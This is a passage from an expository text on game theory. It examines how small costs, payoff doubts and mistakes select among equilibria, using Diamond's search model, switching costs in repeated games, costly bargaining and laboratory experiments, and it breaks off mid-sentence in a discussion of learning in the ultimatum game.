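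Dilmé connects random shocks with irrational players. Suppose that each player has a small probability of being irrational and following a fixed plan, that this plan could be any of the player's plans, and that rational players' payoffs differ slightly from the original ones. Dilmé calls a limit of Nash equilibria of such games a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies, and proves that these are exactly the purifiable equilibria. The two concepts coincide even though purification assumes that everyone is rational but nobody knows the others' payoffs, while players in Dilmé's games know the payoffs of all rational opponents but can't be sure that an opponent is rational.

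Doubt about players' payoffs and doubt about their rationality lead to the same equilibria because the payoff shocks are sometimes large. For each of a player's plans, there is a small chance that her shocks make that plan her best choice whatever the others do. A player with such payoffs behaves the same way as an irrational player who is committed to the plan. An analyst who wants to allow for both kinds of doubt therefore needs only one calculation, which is usually easier with irrational players.

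Stopping at once in Reny's game is purifiable by this standard, because a player who continues may be following a strange plan. (Out, Fight) with a fixed cost on Fight is not purifiable, because the incumbent moves only once and knows its own payoffs. Whatever it believes about the entrant, it accommodates unless the shock to its own payoffs is large.

Dilmé allows a player's shocks at different end points to be related, while Bhaskar and Stinchcombe make them independent. This affects what a player can infer from an unexpected move. If someone who likes continuing in Reny's game also tends to like the outcome in which both get nothing, continuing suggests that she may pick that outcome at her last choice. If the shocks are independent, the most likely reason for continuing may be of little help in predicting that choice.

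### When is a doubt far-fetched?

An analyst who considers every possible doubt about payoffs can predict very little. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that Weinstein and Yildiz's result depends on dropping essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem requires that each action could be the best one whatever the others do. In the joint-project game, this means someone might want to join even if she knew nobody else would.

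If everyone knows that nobody would want to join a partner who is sure to skip, the chain of five situations has no starting point. (Skip, Skip) is then still an equilibrium, however unsure the players are about other aspects of the payoffs. The disagreement about whether a tiny doubt eliminates (Skip, Skip) is therefore partly a factual disagreement about whether anyone would want to join such a partner and whether others believe that someone would.

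Dekel and Fudenberg assume that nobody knows more about a player's payoffs than she does, because they think this is the most common case. The assumption seems right for what a price war would cost an incumbent, but less so for a new product's effect on the incumbent's sales if only the entrant has studied it. Kajii and Morris argue that an analyst who doesn't want to assume even approximate common knowledge of payoffs has no reason to restrict the doubts about payoffs any further. They also see no obvious reason why the literature on refinements has concentrated on independent doubts. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that an analyst may be willing to make stronger assumptions, but suggest that she still work out all the rationalizable strategies to see which of her predictions depend on those assumptions.

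### Choosing which costs to test

The analyst can narrow down the possible costs and doubts by asking three questions about the equilibrium.

1. **Who pays, and when?** She should be able to say what the cost is, such as the lost revenue in a price war, and when the player incurs it. She should also look for a cost on the other tied action. If both actions have one, only the difference matters, and if she can't tell which is larger, she should solve the game both ways.
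2. **Who knows about it?** If everyone knows the cost, she can add it to the payoffs and solve the game again. If only the player who pays knows it, the others have to estimate it. An entrant that thinks the incumbent prefers to fight with probability p should enter only if p is below one half, however small the costs are.
3. **What would a deviation reveal?** She should list the kinds of people who might make the unexpected move, and how common each is compared with the others. For each kind, she should ask what they would do next, and whether meeting them would change what the responding player wants.

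In the entry game with a cost on Fight, the answer depends on the third question. The entrant makes no further move, so the incumbent would fight only if entry changed its view of its own payoffs. The analyst should therefore keep (Out, Fight) as a possibility only if she can describe an entrant whose arrival would make accommodating worse than a price war, for a reason the incumbent could not have known already.

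## Why a vanishing cost differs from no cost

As a test cost shrinks to zero in a fixed finite game, the equilibria converge to equilibria of the game without the cost, but they may converge to only a few of them, sometimes the least expected ones. Analysts often make the cost as small as they can because they assume a tiny cost is almost the same as none, which is therefore only partly right. If something else in the game is also small, the outcome can depend on which of the two is smaller, as it did in the leader-follower game, where the follower could observe the leader's move at a cost.

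### Diamond's search model

Several sellers offer the same good, which costs each of them 4 to make. Each buyer wants one unit and values it at 10. She learns a seller's price only by visiting, and she can always return to a seller she has visited. Her first visit is free, but each further price quote costs her 0.01. The sellers set their prices simultaneously.

Competition might be expected to bring the price close to 4, but the only equilibrium price is 10:

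1. Suppose all sellers charge 7. A buyer who finds a price of 7.009 at her first seller could save 0.009 by going elsewhere, but this would cost her 0.01, so she buys. She has no reason to change her mind about the other prices, because the sellers chose them independently.
2. Each seller can therefore add 0.009 without losing a buyer, so 7 is not an equilibrium price.
3. The same argument applies to every common price below 10. If the prices differ, the cheapest seller can raise its price a little in the same way.
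4. At 10 the argument stops. A seller that charged more would sell nothing, and one that charged less would sell to the same buyers as before, because nobody sees the price before visiting.

If a quote costs a millionth, sellers can only raise their prices by smaller amounts, but the equilibrium price is still 10. Stiglitz (1979), in *Equilibrium in Product Markets with Imperfect Information*, notes that economists had presumed that a market with small search costs would be very similar to one with none.

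In *A Model of Price Adjustment*, Diamond (1971) described how the price rises over time. New buyers arrive in each period and adjust the highest price they will accept in response to recent prices. That limit is slightly above the price they expect, because waiting is costly, so the price climbs until it maximises the sellers' joint profit. Diamond assumed that each store gets a fixed share of the buyers. If stores with low prices attracted more buyers later, he expected the price to settle between the competitive price and the joint-profit price.

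The assumption that the first visit is free matters. Stiglitz shows that if every visit has a cost, however small, nobody goes shopping, because a buyer who expects to pay 10 for a good she values at 10 would lose the cost of the trip. In Diamond's model, buyers purchase more units when the price is lower, so they still gain at the joint-profit price, and that gain can exceed the cost of the first visit.

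### The same market with free quotes

If quotes are free, 10 is still an equilibrium price. Suppose every seller charges 10 and every buyer buys from the first seller she visits. She would find the same price elsewhere, so she is indifferent about looking further. Since nobody looks further, no seller can attract buyers by cutting its price.

When search is free, every price from 4 to 10 is an equilibrium. Suppose all sellers charge 7, and buyers look elsewhere only if they find a price above 7. A seller that charges 7.01 loses all its buyers, because leaving is free, and one that charges 6.99 gains none. Only the equilibrium at 10 is the limit of equilibria with a positive search cost as that cost goes to zero.

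Weak dominance leads to the opposite result. Collecting every free quote is never worse than stopping at the first one, and it is better whenever another seller is cheaper. If we assume buyers collect every quote, sellers are in Bertrand competition and the price falls to 4.

The price rises to 10 only if a quote costs more than the smallest possible price change. Suppose sellers must charge whole cents and a quote costs half a cent. At a common price of 7, a seller who raises the price must raise it by at least a full cent, and a buyer would pay half a cent for another quote to avoid that. Step 2 of Diamond's argument then fails, and every whole-cent price from 4 to 10 is an equilibrium again.

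### A few buyers who compare prices

Now suppose that a share m of buyers enjoy shopping and collect every quote, while the others still pay 0.01 for each quote after the first. This is a simple case of a model by Dale Stahl, which Ellison (2022) presents in *Consumer Search*. It has no equilibrium in which sellers set prices without randomising. At any common price above 4, a seller could win all the shoppers with a tiny cut. At 4, it could raise its price slightly and still sell to the buyers who don't compare.

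In equilibrium, the sellers therefore randomise, and the buyers who don't compare purchase at the first seller they visit. The highest price is either 10 or the price at which one more quote would save a buyer exactly 0.01 on average. With two sellers, Ellison's equations give these prices:

| Share of buyers who compare | Highest price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.99 |
| 0.3% | 7.34 | 7.33 |
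| 1% | 5.00 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 4.10 | 4.09 |

When the cost of a quote and m are both small, the price is roughly 4 plus the cost divided by m, up to a limit of 10. If the cost shrinks while m stays fixed, the price approaches 4. If m shrinks while the cost stays fixed, the price approaches 10. If both shrink and the cost is always three times m, the price approaches 7. By choosing the ratio, we can reach every price that is an equilibrium when quotes are free.

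Small search costs have a much smaller effect if the products differ. In another of Ellison's examples, two sellers offer different versions of a product, and a buyer has to visit each seller to find out how well its version suits her. A poor match lowers the product's value to her by a random amount between 0 and 1. If each visit costs s, each seller charges its production cost plus a markup of 1/(2 − √(2s)), which is 0.5 when s = 0 and about 0.54 when s = 0.01. The price doesn't jump when s rises above zero, because buyers who dislike the first product have reason to visit the second seller even if they expect the same price. In Diamond's market, a buyer who expects equal prices gains nothing from a second quote, so any positive cost stops her from getting one.

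*Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025) describes Diamond's result as a hold-up problem, in which one side exploits a cost the other has already paid. A buyer who leaves a seller must pay to visit another, so she accepts a price slightly above the one she expected. The paper applies this to sellers who compete by telling buyers about their products. If all buyers have the same positive search cost, they stop at the first seller and learn nothing useful there.

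### Learning before a seller makes an offer

A small cost of learning can also hurt a buyer who deals with only one seller. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2020) models a buyer who doesn't know what an object is worth to her. She can buy any signal about its value, from a vague hint to the exact number. The seller names a price without seeing which signal she bought or what she learned. She accepts if her estimate of the value is at least the price. In the paper's main example, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the object costs the seller nothing.

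Suppose first that all signals are free. If the buyer learns the exact value, the seller charges 0.5 and sells half the time. On average, the seller then earns 0.25 and the buyer gets 0.125.

There are also equilibria in which the buyer ignores free information. If she expects a price of 0.6, she only needs to know whether the value is above 0.6, so she loses nothing by not learning more. Her ignorance can keep the price at 0.6, where the seller earns 0.24. A fully informed buyer would accept a price of 0.5 half the time, which would earn the seller 0.25, so he would cut his price. But if her signal confuses some values between 0.5 and 0.6 with lower ones, so that her estimate reaches 0.5 at most 48% of the time, the cut would earn him no more than 0.24.

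There is an equilibrium of this kind for every price p from 0.5 to about 0.715. In each one, the buyer buys exactly when the value is above p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) and the buyer gets (1 − p)²/2 on average.

| Price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |

Both players are worse off at higher prices, so they rank the equilibria in the same order. Now let signals have a cost that increases smoothly with how informative they are. Ravid and colleagues prove that as this cost goes to zero, the equilibria converge to the last row of the table, which is the worst for both players. Their argument has four steps:

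1. If the buyer learns anything, the seller must randomise. If the price were certain, she would pay only for a signal that told her whether to buy, so she would have just two possible estimates. The seller would set the price equal to one of them. At the higher estimate she would gain nothing from buying, and at the lower one she would always buy, so in either case she would have done better to save the cost of the signal.
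2. She pays to distinguish between two estimates only if the price might fall between them. The seller's possible prices must therefore cover the whole range of her estimates.
3. The seller randomises over a range of prices only if they all give him the same profit. The probability that she accepts a price must therefore equal that profit divided by the price.
4. This pattern persists as the cost goes to zero. Only one of the free-learning equilibria has it, and it is the one in which the seller's profit is lowest.

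Suppose the cost is k times the variance of the buyer's estimates. Whenever k is below about 0.75, the buyer uses the signal from the worst equilibrium. The seller charges about 0.715 with probability 1 − k/0.75, and otherwise picks a price at random between about 0.20 and 0.87. As k approaches zero, the probability that he charges 0.715 approaches 1. At k = 0.0075, it is 99%.

As in the search market, weak dominance selects the opposite equilibrium. If learning is free, learning the exact value is a best response to any price, and every other signal is worse at some prices. Deleting weakly dominated signals therefore leaves the equilibrium that is best for both players. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than being able to get it at a small cost, and suggest that a mandatory information session may help buyers more than a brochure.

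The result still holds if the seller has a random production cost that only he knows. For some unusual distributions of the value, the limit still gives the seller his lowest equilibrium profit, but it may not be the worst equilibrium for the buyer.

In other games, the form of a learning cost can matter as much as its size. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2021) studies a large group of people who each decide whether to invest. Suppose investing pays θ + s − 1, where s is the share of people who invest and θ measures economic conditions. If everyone knows that θ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does.

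Now suppose that people don't know θ but can buy information about it at a cost that shrinks to zero. Morris and Yang show that if people cannot perfectly distinguish between arbitrarily close values of θ, then under a further technical condition only one equilibrium remains in the limit. In the example, people invest if θ is above one half, which is the best choice for someone who thinks every value of s is equally likely. But many equilibria remain if perfect distinctions have a low cost, as they do under a popular measure of information cost based on entropy, which ignores how close together the values are. The equilibria that remain as the cost of information goes to zero therefore depend on how that cost is measured.

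### A cost of changing actions

Shops pay to print new price lists, and firms pay to enter or leave a market. Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, study such costs in games that last a fixed length of time, where players can change their actions only at regular intervals. We can see the effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts 100 days, with these payoffs per day:

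| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each change of action costs 0.5, though the first choice is free. Two players who always cooperate get 300 each, so one switch costs less than 0.2% of that payoff.

If players choose once a day, the cost makes no difference. On the last day, a player gains 1 by defecting if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects. Both gains exceed the switching cost of 0.5, so both players defect. Anyone who cooperated until then would incur that cost on the last day anyway, so switching a day earlier adds no cost. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so both players defect from the first day.

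If players choose once an hour, the last step of this argument fails:

- **Less than 6 hours left.** Nobody changes. Punishing a defector gains at most 2 × 6/24 = 0.5, which is no more than the switch costs, and cheating a cooperator gains even less.
- **Between 6 and 12 hours left.** Punishing is worth the cost. Cheating is not, because it gains less than 0.5 even if the other player never responds.
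- **More than 12 hours left.** Cheating would pay if it went unpunished. But the other player punishes an hour later, so the cheat gains about 0.04 in the first hour, pays 0.5 for the switch, and then gets 2 a day instead of 3.

Cooperating for all 100 days is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, although defecting throughout is one too. In this example, cooperation is possible if a switch costs more than one period's gain from cheating:

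| Switching cost | Time between choices | One period's gain from cheating | Is cooperation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 0.042 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1 hour | 0.042 | No |
| 0.01 | 10 minutes | 0.007 | Yes |

Lipman and Wang show that only the ratio of the switching cost to the length of a period matters. Multiplying the cost, the period length and the length of the game by the same number only rescales the payoffs, and the length of the game is irrelevant because they reason backwards from the end. A cost of 0.01 would still decide whether cooperation was possible in a game that lasted 100 years.

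Whether small switching costs support cooperation also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a cooperator whose partner defects gets 1.5 a day instead of 0. A player then gains 0.5 a day by punishing and 1 a day by cheating. With a switching cost of 0.5, cheating is worthwhile if more than 12 hours are left, but punishing is worthwhile only if more than 24 hours are left. A player can therefore cheat 20 hours before the end without being punished, and cooperation unravels from there. Lipman and Wang prove that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, small switching costs can support cooperation when players gain more by punishing than by cheating, but not when they gain less.

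In other games, switching costs remove equilibria. Suppose the joint-project game with a joining cost of 0.01 is repeated every few seconds, payoffs are measured per day, and each change of action costs 0.01. Someone who joins alone loses 0.01 a day, so in the last day stopping would cost her more than it would save. Her partner gains 0.99 a day by joining her, so he will switch unless less than about 15 minutes are left. Each player can therefore bring about joint success by joining and waiting. Lipman and Wang show that this reasoning extends back to the start, so the only equilibrium outcome is for both to join throughout. They prove this for coordination games in which the equilibrium that is better for both players is also the less risky one.

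A vanishing cost can't create a new equilibrium in a fixed game. Cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a new equilibrium, but it survives as the switching cost vanishes only if the periods get shorter too, which changes the game at every step. If players keep choosing once an hour, cooperation stops being an equilibrium as soon as the cost falls below 0.042.

*Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) studies games with no last period. The usual result for such games, the folk theorem, is that players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than she could guarantee herself. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A player can guarantee herself 0.75 on average by choosing A at random a quarter of the time, so equilibrium payoffs range from 0.75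 to 3.

Random play requires frequent switching, which is expensive if each switch costs many periods' worth of payoff. Without random play, a player cannot guarantee herself more than 0, because the other player can always choose the opposite action. If the switching cost and the length of a period both go to zero, but the cost grows relative to one period's payoff, the equilibrium payoffs include every combination in which each player gets between 0 and 3. If the cost instead shrinks relative to one period's payoff, the folk theorem's usual range returns. Lipman and Wang point out that most models of competition over time omit the cost of changing prices because it is small relative to a firm's total profits, although it may be large relative to a day's profit.

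Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024) find in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs* that switching costs harm a player in an infinitely repeated game without discounting, but can benefit her if the game is finite or players discount the future.

### A cost of coming to the table

*Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli, 1999) adds a cost to Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 bargaining model. Two people, A and B, take turns proposing how to split a surplus of 1. Suppose each values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. In Rubinstein's model they agree at once, and A, who proposes first, gets about 0.53.

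Anderlini and Felli assume that both people must pay to take part in each round, perhaps by giving up other work. They decide simultaneously whether to pay, and if either stays away, the round is lost. Never taking part is always a subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the costs are. Suppose both expect that they will never agree in later rounds, and it is A's turn to propose:

1. If both came, B's cost would already be sunk, and rejecting an offer would leave B with nothing. B would accept any share, so A would offer nothing.
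2. B can foresee this and stays away to save the cost.
3. A has nobody to bargain with, so A stays away too.

The same reasoning applies when B proposes. This equilibrium, in which the players never agree, resembles (Skip, Skip) with a cost of joining, but it is harder to escape. In the joint-project game, if one player joins first and the other sees it, the other has a reason to join too. Anderlini and Felli show that never agreeing is still an equilibrium when one person pays first and the other sees it, because the responder still expects to get nothing.

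Agreement is possible if B can expect a reward for rejecting a poor offer. The best reward is a very good deal in the next round, when B proposes. If each person's cost is 0.01, B could get at most 0.98 in that round after both costs, which is worth 0.882 now. This exceeds the cost of taking part, so there are equilibria with agreement. A's share in an immediate agreement can be anything from 0.118 to 0.99, and the same agreements can occur after a delay. As the costs go to zero, this range widens to between 0.1 and 1 rather than narrowing to Rubinstein's 0.53. If each cost is 0.4, the reward is worth only 0.18, less than the cost of taking part, so the two never agree, even though an agreement would leave them 0.2 in total after both costs.

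With a fixed last round, any positive cost prevents agreement, even a cost of a millionth with a deadline after a hundred rounds. The responder in the last round would get nothing and therefore stays away. The round before is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

The jump comes from making attendance optional. If the costs are zero but attendance is still optional, never attending remains an equilibrium, because a person who expects the other to stay away is indifferent about coming. This equilibrium doesn't exist in Rubinstein's model, where the players have to take part. A vanishing cost therefore approximates the game with free, optional attendance, not the game that Rubinstein solved.

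Anderlini and Felli show that no equilibrium is efficient after every possible history, so we cannot assume that sensible people would simply choose an efficient one. If the two people always agreed at once, the responder would be indifferent between accepting an offer and waiting for the next round, so she could stay away, save the cost, and agree one round later. Agreement therefore depends on the threat of wasteful delay. Anderlini and Felli then model renegotiation as a chance that both people forget what has happened so far. If this chance is high enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that they never agree, whatever the costs. Forgetting is an unusual way to represent renegotiation, and Anderlini and Felli call the result a first step.

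The no-agreement equilibrium is sensitive to other small changes. If A could send B a binding offer of one half before B decided whether to come, B would come and accept it, since half is worth more than the 0.01 cost of coming. A small doubt about A's behavior can also eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose a fraction q of proposers always come to their own rounds and offer half. If B expects everyone else to stay away, coming to A's first round is worth q/2 to B, so B comes if q is above 2%. An ordinary A would then come too and offer almost nothing, which B would accept because the cost of coming is already sunk. Never agreeing is therefore not an equilibrium when q is above 2%, but it still is when q is 1%.

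### Comparing the small quantities

To predict the outcome of a game with a small cost, the analyst needs to know what the cost is small compared with.

1. **List every small quantity, including those that the model sets to zero.** Besides the cost, these may include the chance of a mistake, the share of unusual players, the length of a period and the smallest possible price change. A long horizon belongs on the list too, because it makes each period small.
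2. **Express them in the same units at the decision where the cost matters.** As in the leader-follower game, this means multiplying a probability by what the player would gain or lose. For a buyer in a shop, the cost of a quote should be compared with the average saving from one more quote, not with the price of the good.
3. **Solve the game for each ordering and report the threshold.** Letting one quantity go to zero first amounts to assuming that it is negligible compared with the others. If both quantities have realistic values, the analyst should also solve the game at those values, because the limits may both be poor approximations.

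Applied to four of the games, the steps give the following predictions.

| Game | Cost | Compare it with | If the cost is much smaller | If the cost is much larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a good worth 10 that costs 4 to make | One more quote | 6 times the share of buyers who compare all prices | Price near 4 | Price near 10 |
| Leader-follower | One look | Chance of a mistake, times the loss from a wrong response | Follower looks, leader chooses Big | Without randomising: no look, leader chooses Small |
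| Prisoner's Dilemma (lone cooperator gets 0) | One change of action | One period's gain from cheating | Both always defect | Cooperation is also possible |
| Bargaining | Attending one round | Half the share of proposers who always offer half | Never agreeing is not an equilibrium | Never agreeing is an equilibrium |

If the analyst can't estimate the ratio, she should report both predictions and the point at which one replaces the other. In the search market where a quote costs 0.01, that point is reached when about 0.17% of buyers compare prices. Below that share, the highest price is 10. If 1% of buyers compare prices, no seller charges much more than 5.

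## Whether people play the equilibria that survive

Solving a game at realistic costs predicts what people do if they calculate correctly and trust each other to do the same, but real players often do neither. They may abandon an equilibrium that passes every formal test, because even a very small doubt about the other player can make it better to deviate. They may also keep playing an equilibrium that most refinements reject, because nothing they experience shows them that it is a mistake.

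### How much doubt an equilibrium can bear

The belief threshold of (Skip, Skip) is only 1% when joining costs 0.01, while the threshold of (Join, Join) is 60% when joining costs 0.4. Both equilibria are strict, but the second is a much safer prediction.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten turned this comparison into a criterion called risk dominance in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, we calculate for each equilibrium what each player would lose by leaving it while the other stays, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant.

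We can also find the risk-dominant equilibrium by adding the players' belief thresholds. If a player loses L by leaving one equilibrium and G by leaving the other, her threshold t in the first is L/(L + G), so L/G = t/(1 − t). The product of the L's is larger than the product of the G's when t₁t₂ > (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂), which simplifies to t₁ + t₂ > 1. Kajii and Morris showed that an equilibrium survives small doubts about payoffs under this condition.

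| Cost of joining | Threshold of (Join, Join) | Threshold of (Skip, Skip) | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | (Join, Join) |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% | (Join, Join) |
| 0.7 | 30% | 70% | (Skip, Skip) |

In the last row both players would still be better off joining, since each would get 0.3 instead of 0.

Doubt matters more in larger groups. If six people must all join, joining costs 0.4, and each of the others joins with probability q, the project succeeds with probability q⁵. Joining is then worthwhile only if q is above 83%, compared with 40% for two people. Experiments with minimum-effort games show the same pattern. In these games everyone chooses an effort level, pays for it, and receives a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group. Pairs usually coordinate on high effort, while larger groups often fall to the minimum. In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination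 Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015), the gains from coordination were small compared with the cost of failing to coordinate, and groups without a leader converged to the least efficient equilibrium.

Risk dominance does less well at predicting who will lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) let two firms choose their output either early or after waiting to see what the other had done. Van Damme and Hurkens (1999) had predicted that the firm with lower costs would lead, because committing early is less risky for it. Sixty students played 20 rounds. According to Hildenbrand's (2010) survey of such experiments, *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, the low-cost firm led in only 31% of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18%. In about half the rounds, both firms moved at the same time, usually early, so they reached neither of the equilibria that risk dominance compares. Play didn't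 move towards the predicted equilibrium as the players gained experience.

### Leaders whose moves are hard to see

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction that even slight noise removes the leader's advantage if nobody randomises. Their subjects were 120 economics students in Berlin, 40 for each level of noise. The game had the same structure as the one with Big and Small quantities. If the leader chose Big and the follower yielded, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. If the leader chose Small and the follower matched, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Each student played five rounds, each against a new partner.

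| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing Big, round 1 | Leaders choosing Big, round 5 | Big and Yield, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| 1% | 65% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | 35% | 70% | 47% |

Noise of 1% did not remove the leader's advantage. Noise of 10% reduced it at first, but leaders recovered it with experience. In an extra session with 10% noise, 22 students played ten rounds. Three of the 11 leaders chose Big in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds.

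In the equilibrium where the leader always chooses Small, followers ignore the signal and match. But followers who saw a signal of Big matched less than 8% of the time. Leaders chose Big because they learned that followers believed the signal.

Huck and Müller suggest that experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium that preserves commitment. In that equilibrium, leaders choose Big 99% of the time with 1% noise and 90% of the time with 10% noise. The final shares were 95% and 82%, which did not differ significantly from the predictions, but the samples were only 20 and 11 leaders.

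The followers' choices fit this equilibrium less well. A follower who sees a signal of Small should yield 49% of the time with 1% noise, because the signal is as likely to be false as true, and 37.5% of the time with 10% noise. Across all the rounds in Huck and Müller's tables, followers yielded 4 times out of 18 with 1% noise and 10 times out of 84 with 10% noise. Most followers took the signal at face value, which explains why the leader's advantage survived more simply than the mixed equilibrium does. Behaviour also shifted gradually with the noise instead of jumping when noise appeared.

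### Paying to look

Morgan and Várdy (2004) ran the corresponding experiment with a follower who has to pay to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders in this experiment lost the value of commitment when looking was expensive but kept it when looking was cheap. The second result contradicts the pure equilibrium.

The mixed equilibria preserve commitment at low costs, but in them followers look half the time whether a look costs 0.01 or 0.4. This is an odd prediction, because people who weigh the cost of looking against its benefit would probably look less often as the cost rose.

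### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a theory in 1995 that allows for this. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. Each player's expected payoffs account for the others' mistakes. In the most common version, called logit, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how precise the player is. At λ = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and when λ is large she almost always picks the best action. Trembles are mistakes too, but here the probability of a mistake is not taken to zero, and it depends on how much payoff the player would lose.

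To apply this to the leader-follower game, suppose λ = 5 for both players, so an action with a payoff 0.2 higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose also, to keep the calculation short, that the follower chooses only among his three sensible plans: looking and responding correctly, yielding blindly, and matching blindly.

| Cost of a look | Leader chooses Big | Follower looks | Leader's average payoff |
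|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84% | 67% | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 63% | 4.90 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 59% | 4.85 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 5% | 4.00 |

Without mistakes, the pure equilibrium gives the leader 4 in every row. We can see why it fails at a cost of 0.01 by starting from it:

1. Suppose the leader always chose Small. Looking would waste 0.01, but the follower would hardly notice such a small loss, so he would still look about 49% of the time.
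2. If he looks about half the time, the leader gets almost the same from Big and Small, so she chooses Big about 46% of the time.
3. The follower is now very unsure what she has done. A look is worth far more than 0.01, so he looks more often, and Big becomes the better choice for her.

At a cost of 0.6 the first step fails, because looking needlessly is an expensive mistake and the follower rarely makes it.

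The change isn't smooth everywhere. At a cost of 0.3, the same model has three equilibria, in which the leader chooses Big about 61%, 19% or 7% of the time. Different groups in an experiment might then settle on different conventions at the same cost.

*The Fragility of Commitment* also uses quantal response equilibrium to model bounded rationality, and this restores the value of commitment. When the leader can choose any quantity, her mistakes make her output uncertain, which gives the follower a reason to look at it, just as the random errors in output discussed earlier did.

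A weakness of the theory is that the analyst has to choose λ. A high λ gives predictions close to some Nash equilibrium and a low one gives nearly random choices, so an analyst who can pick any λ can fit a lot of data. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, suggests a way to limit the choice. In some games, play stops settling down when players respond to each other more accurately. Compte raises accuracy from its lowest level until the players' adjustment to each other becomes unstable, and treats that level as a barrier to learning. The leader-follower game seems a natural candidate for this method, since play near its high-commitment equilibrium tends to cycle.

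### Choosing not to know

Sometimes a player gains by refusing information. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), players A and B each demanded part of 100 points. Both got what they asked for if the demands added up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. A chose first. If B is going to see A's demand, A can ask for 99, since B would do better to take 1 than nothing. So B should commit not to look, as long as A can see the commitment. A then has to guess B's demand, and an equal split is the obvious guess.

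The experiment had 254 participants and 15 rounds. When A could see B's decision, fewer than 40% of the B players chose not to look at the information at first, but more than 85% did so by the end. When B didn't look, A asked for exactly 50 about 90% of the time. B players earned 46.3 points on average when they didn't look and 31.2 when they did. Those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to do it again.

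In two other versions, A could not see B's decision. Looking and then taking whatever A had left was never worse for B than choosing blindly and was usually better, so not looking was weakly dominated. B players still chose not to look in 18% of cases when they decided before A moved, and in 11% when they decided afterwards. Poulsen and Roos found no significant trend over time in the first version. The mistake wasn't trivial, since B players who didn't look in that version earned 21 points and those who looked earned 34.

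In both results, the theory failed to predict behavior exactly but got its direction right. Most people avoided information when it hurt them, though only after gaining experience. Most also got information when it helped them, but a minority continued to do this badly.

### Repeated deletion in the laboratory

A 2006 experiment by Wieland Müller, which Hildenbrand describes, tests repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies more directly. Two firms can produce in two periods, and they see each other's first-period output before deciding how much to add. The game has many subgame perfect equilibria, but only those in which one firm leads and the other follows survive the deletion. Ten pairs of students played 25 rounds each, and eight of the 250 outcomes were close to the prediction.

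With experience, total output matched that in a market where the firms chose simultaneously. The same pairs played together throughout, so they could also try to restrict output jointly, which the one-shot theory doesn't cover. But they never came close to the leader-follower outcome, which suggests that people don't carry out many rounds of this reasoning or don't trust others to.

### Small search costs

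Diamond's search model also predicts an abrupt change, with sellers charging the monopoly price as soon as a price quote costs more than the smallest possible price change. Douglas Davis and Charles Holt (1996) tested this prediction in *Consumer Search Costs and Market Performance*. Prices in their laboratory markets were higher when buyers had to pay to see them than when all prices were public, but sellers did not consistently charge the monopoly price.

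One explanation is that some buyers mistakenly look around even when they can expect to save less than a quote costs. A few such buyers can be enough to bring prices down, as can a few who enjoy shopping. As in the leader-follower game, the exact equilibrium requires that nobody makes a mistake that costs almost nothing.

### Why learning can leave a bad choice alone

Experience may not remove weakly dominated choices. Such a choice is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse, but a player learns that it is bad only when she meets a situation in which it hurts her. If those situations become rare, she has few chances to learn.

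John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1995) used the ultimatum game to study this in *Learning to Be Imperfect*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A rational responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. The threat to reject a low offer is not credible, just like the incumbent's threat to fight in the standard entry game.

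In a simple version of the ultimatum game, the proposer divides 10. A Fair offer gives each player 5, and every responder accepts it. A Low offer gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2 if she accepts, and both get nothing if she rejects. A share x of proposers make Low offers, and a share y of responders plan to reject them. A Low offer earns the proposer 8(1 − y) on average, which is less than a Fair offer earns if y is above 37.5%. A responder who plans to reject loses 2x on average, because her plan matters only when she meets a Low offer.

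Suppose strategies spread in proportion to how much better they do than the average, which is a common model of learning by imitation called the replicator dynamic. The starting point then decides the outcome:

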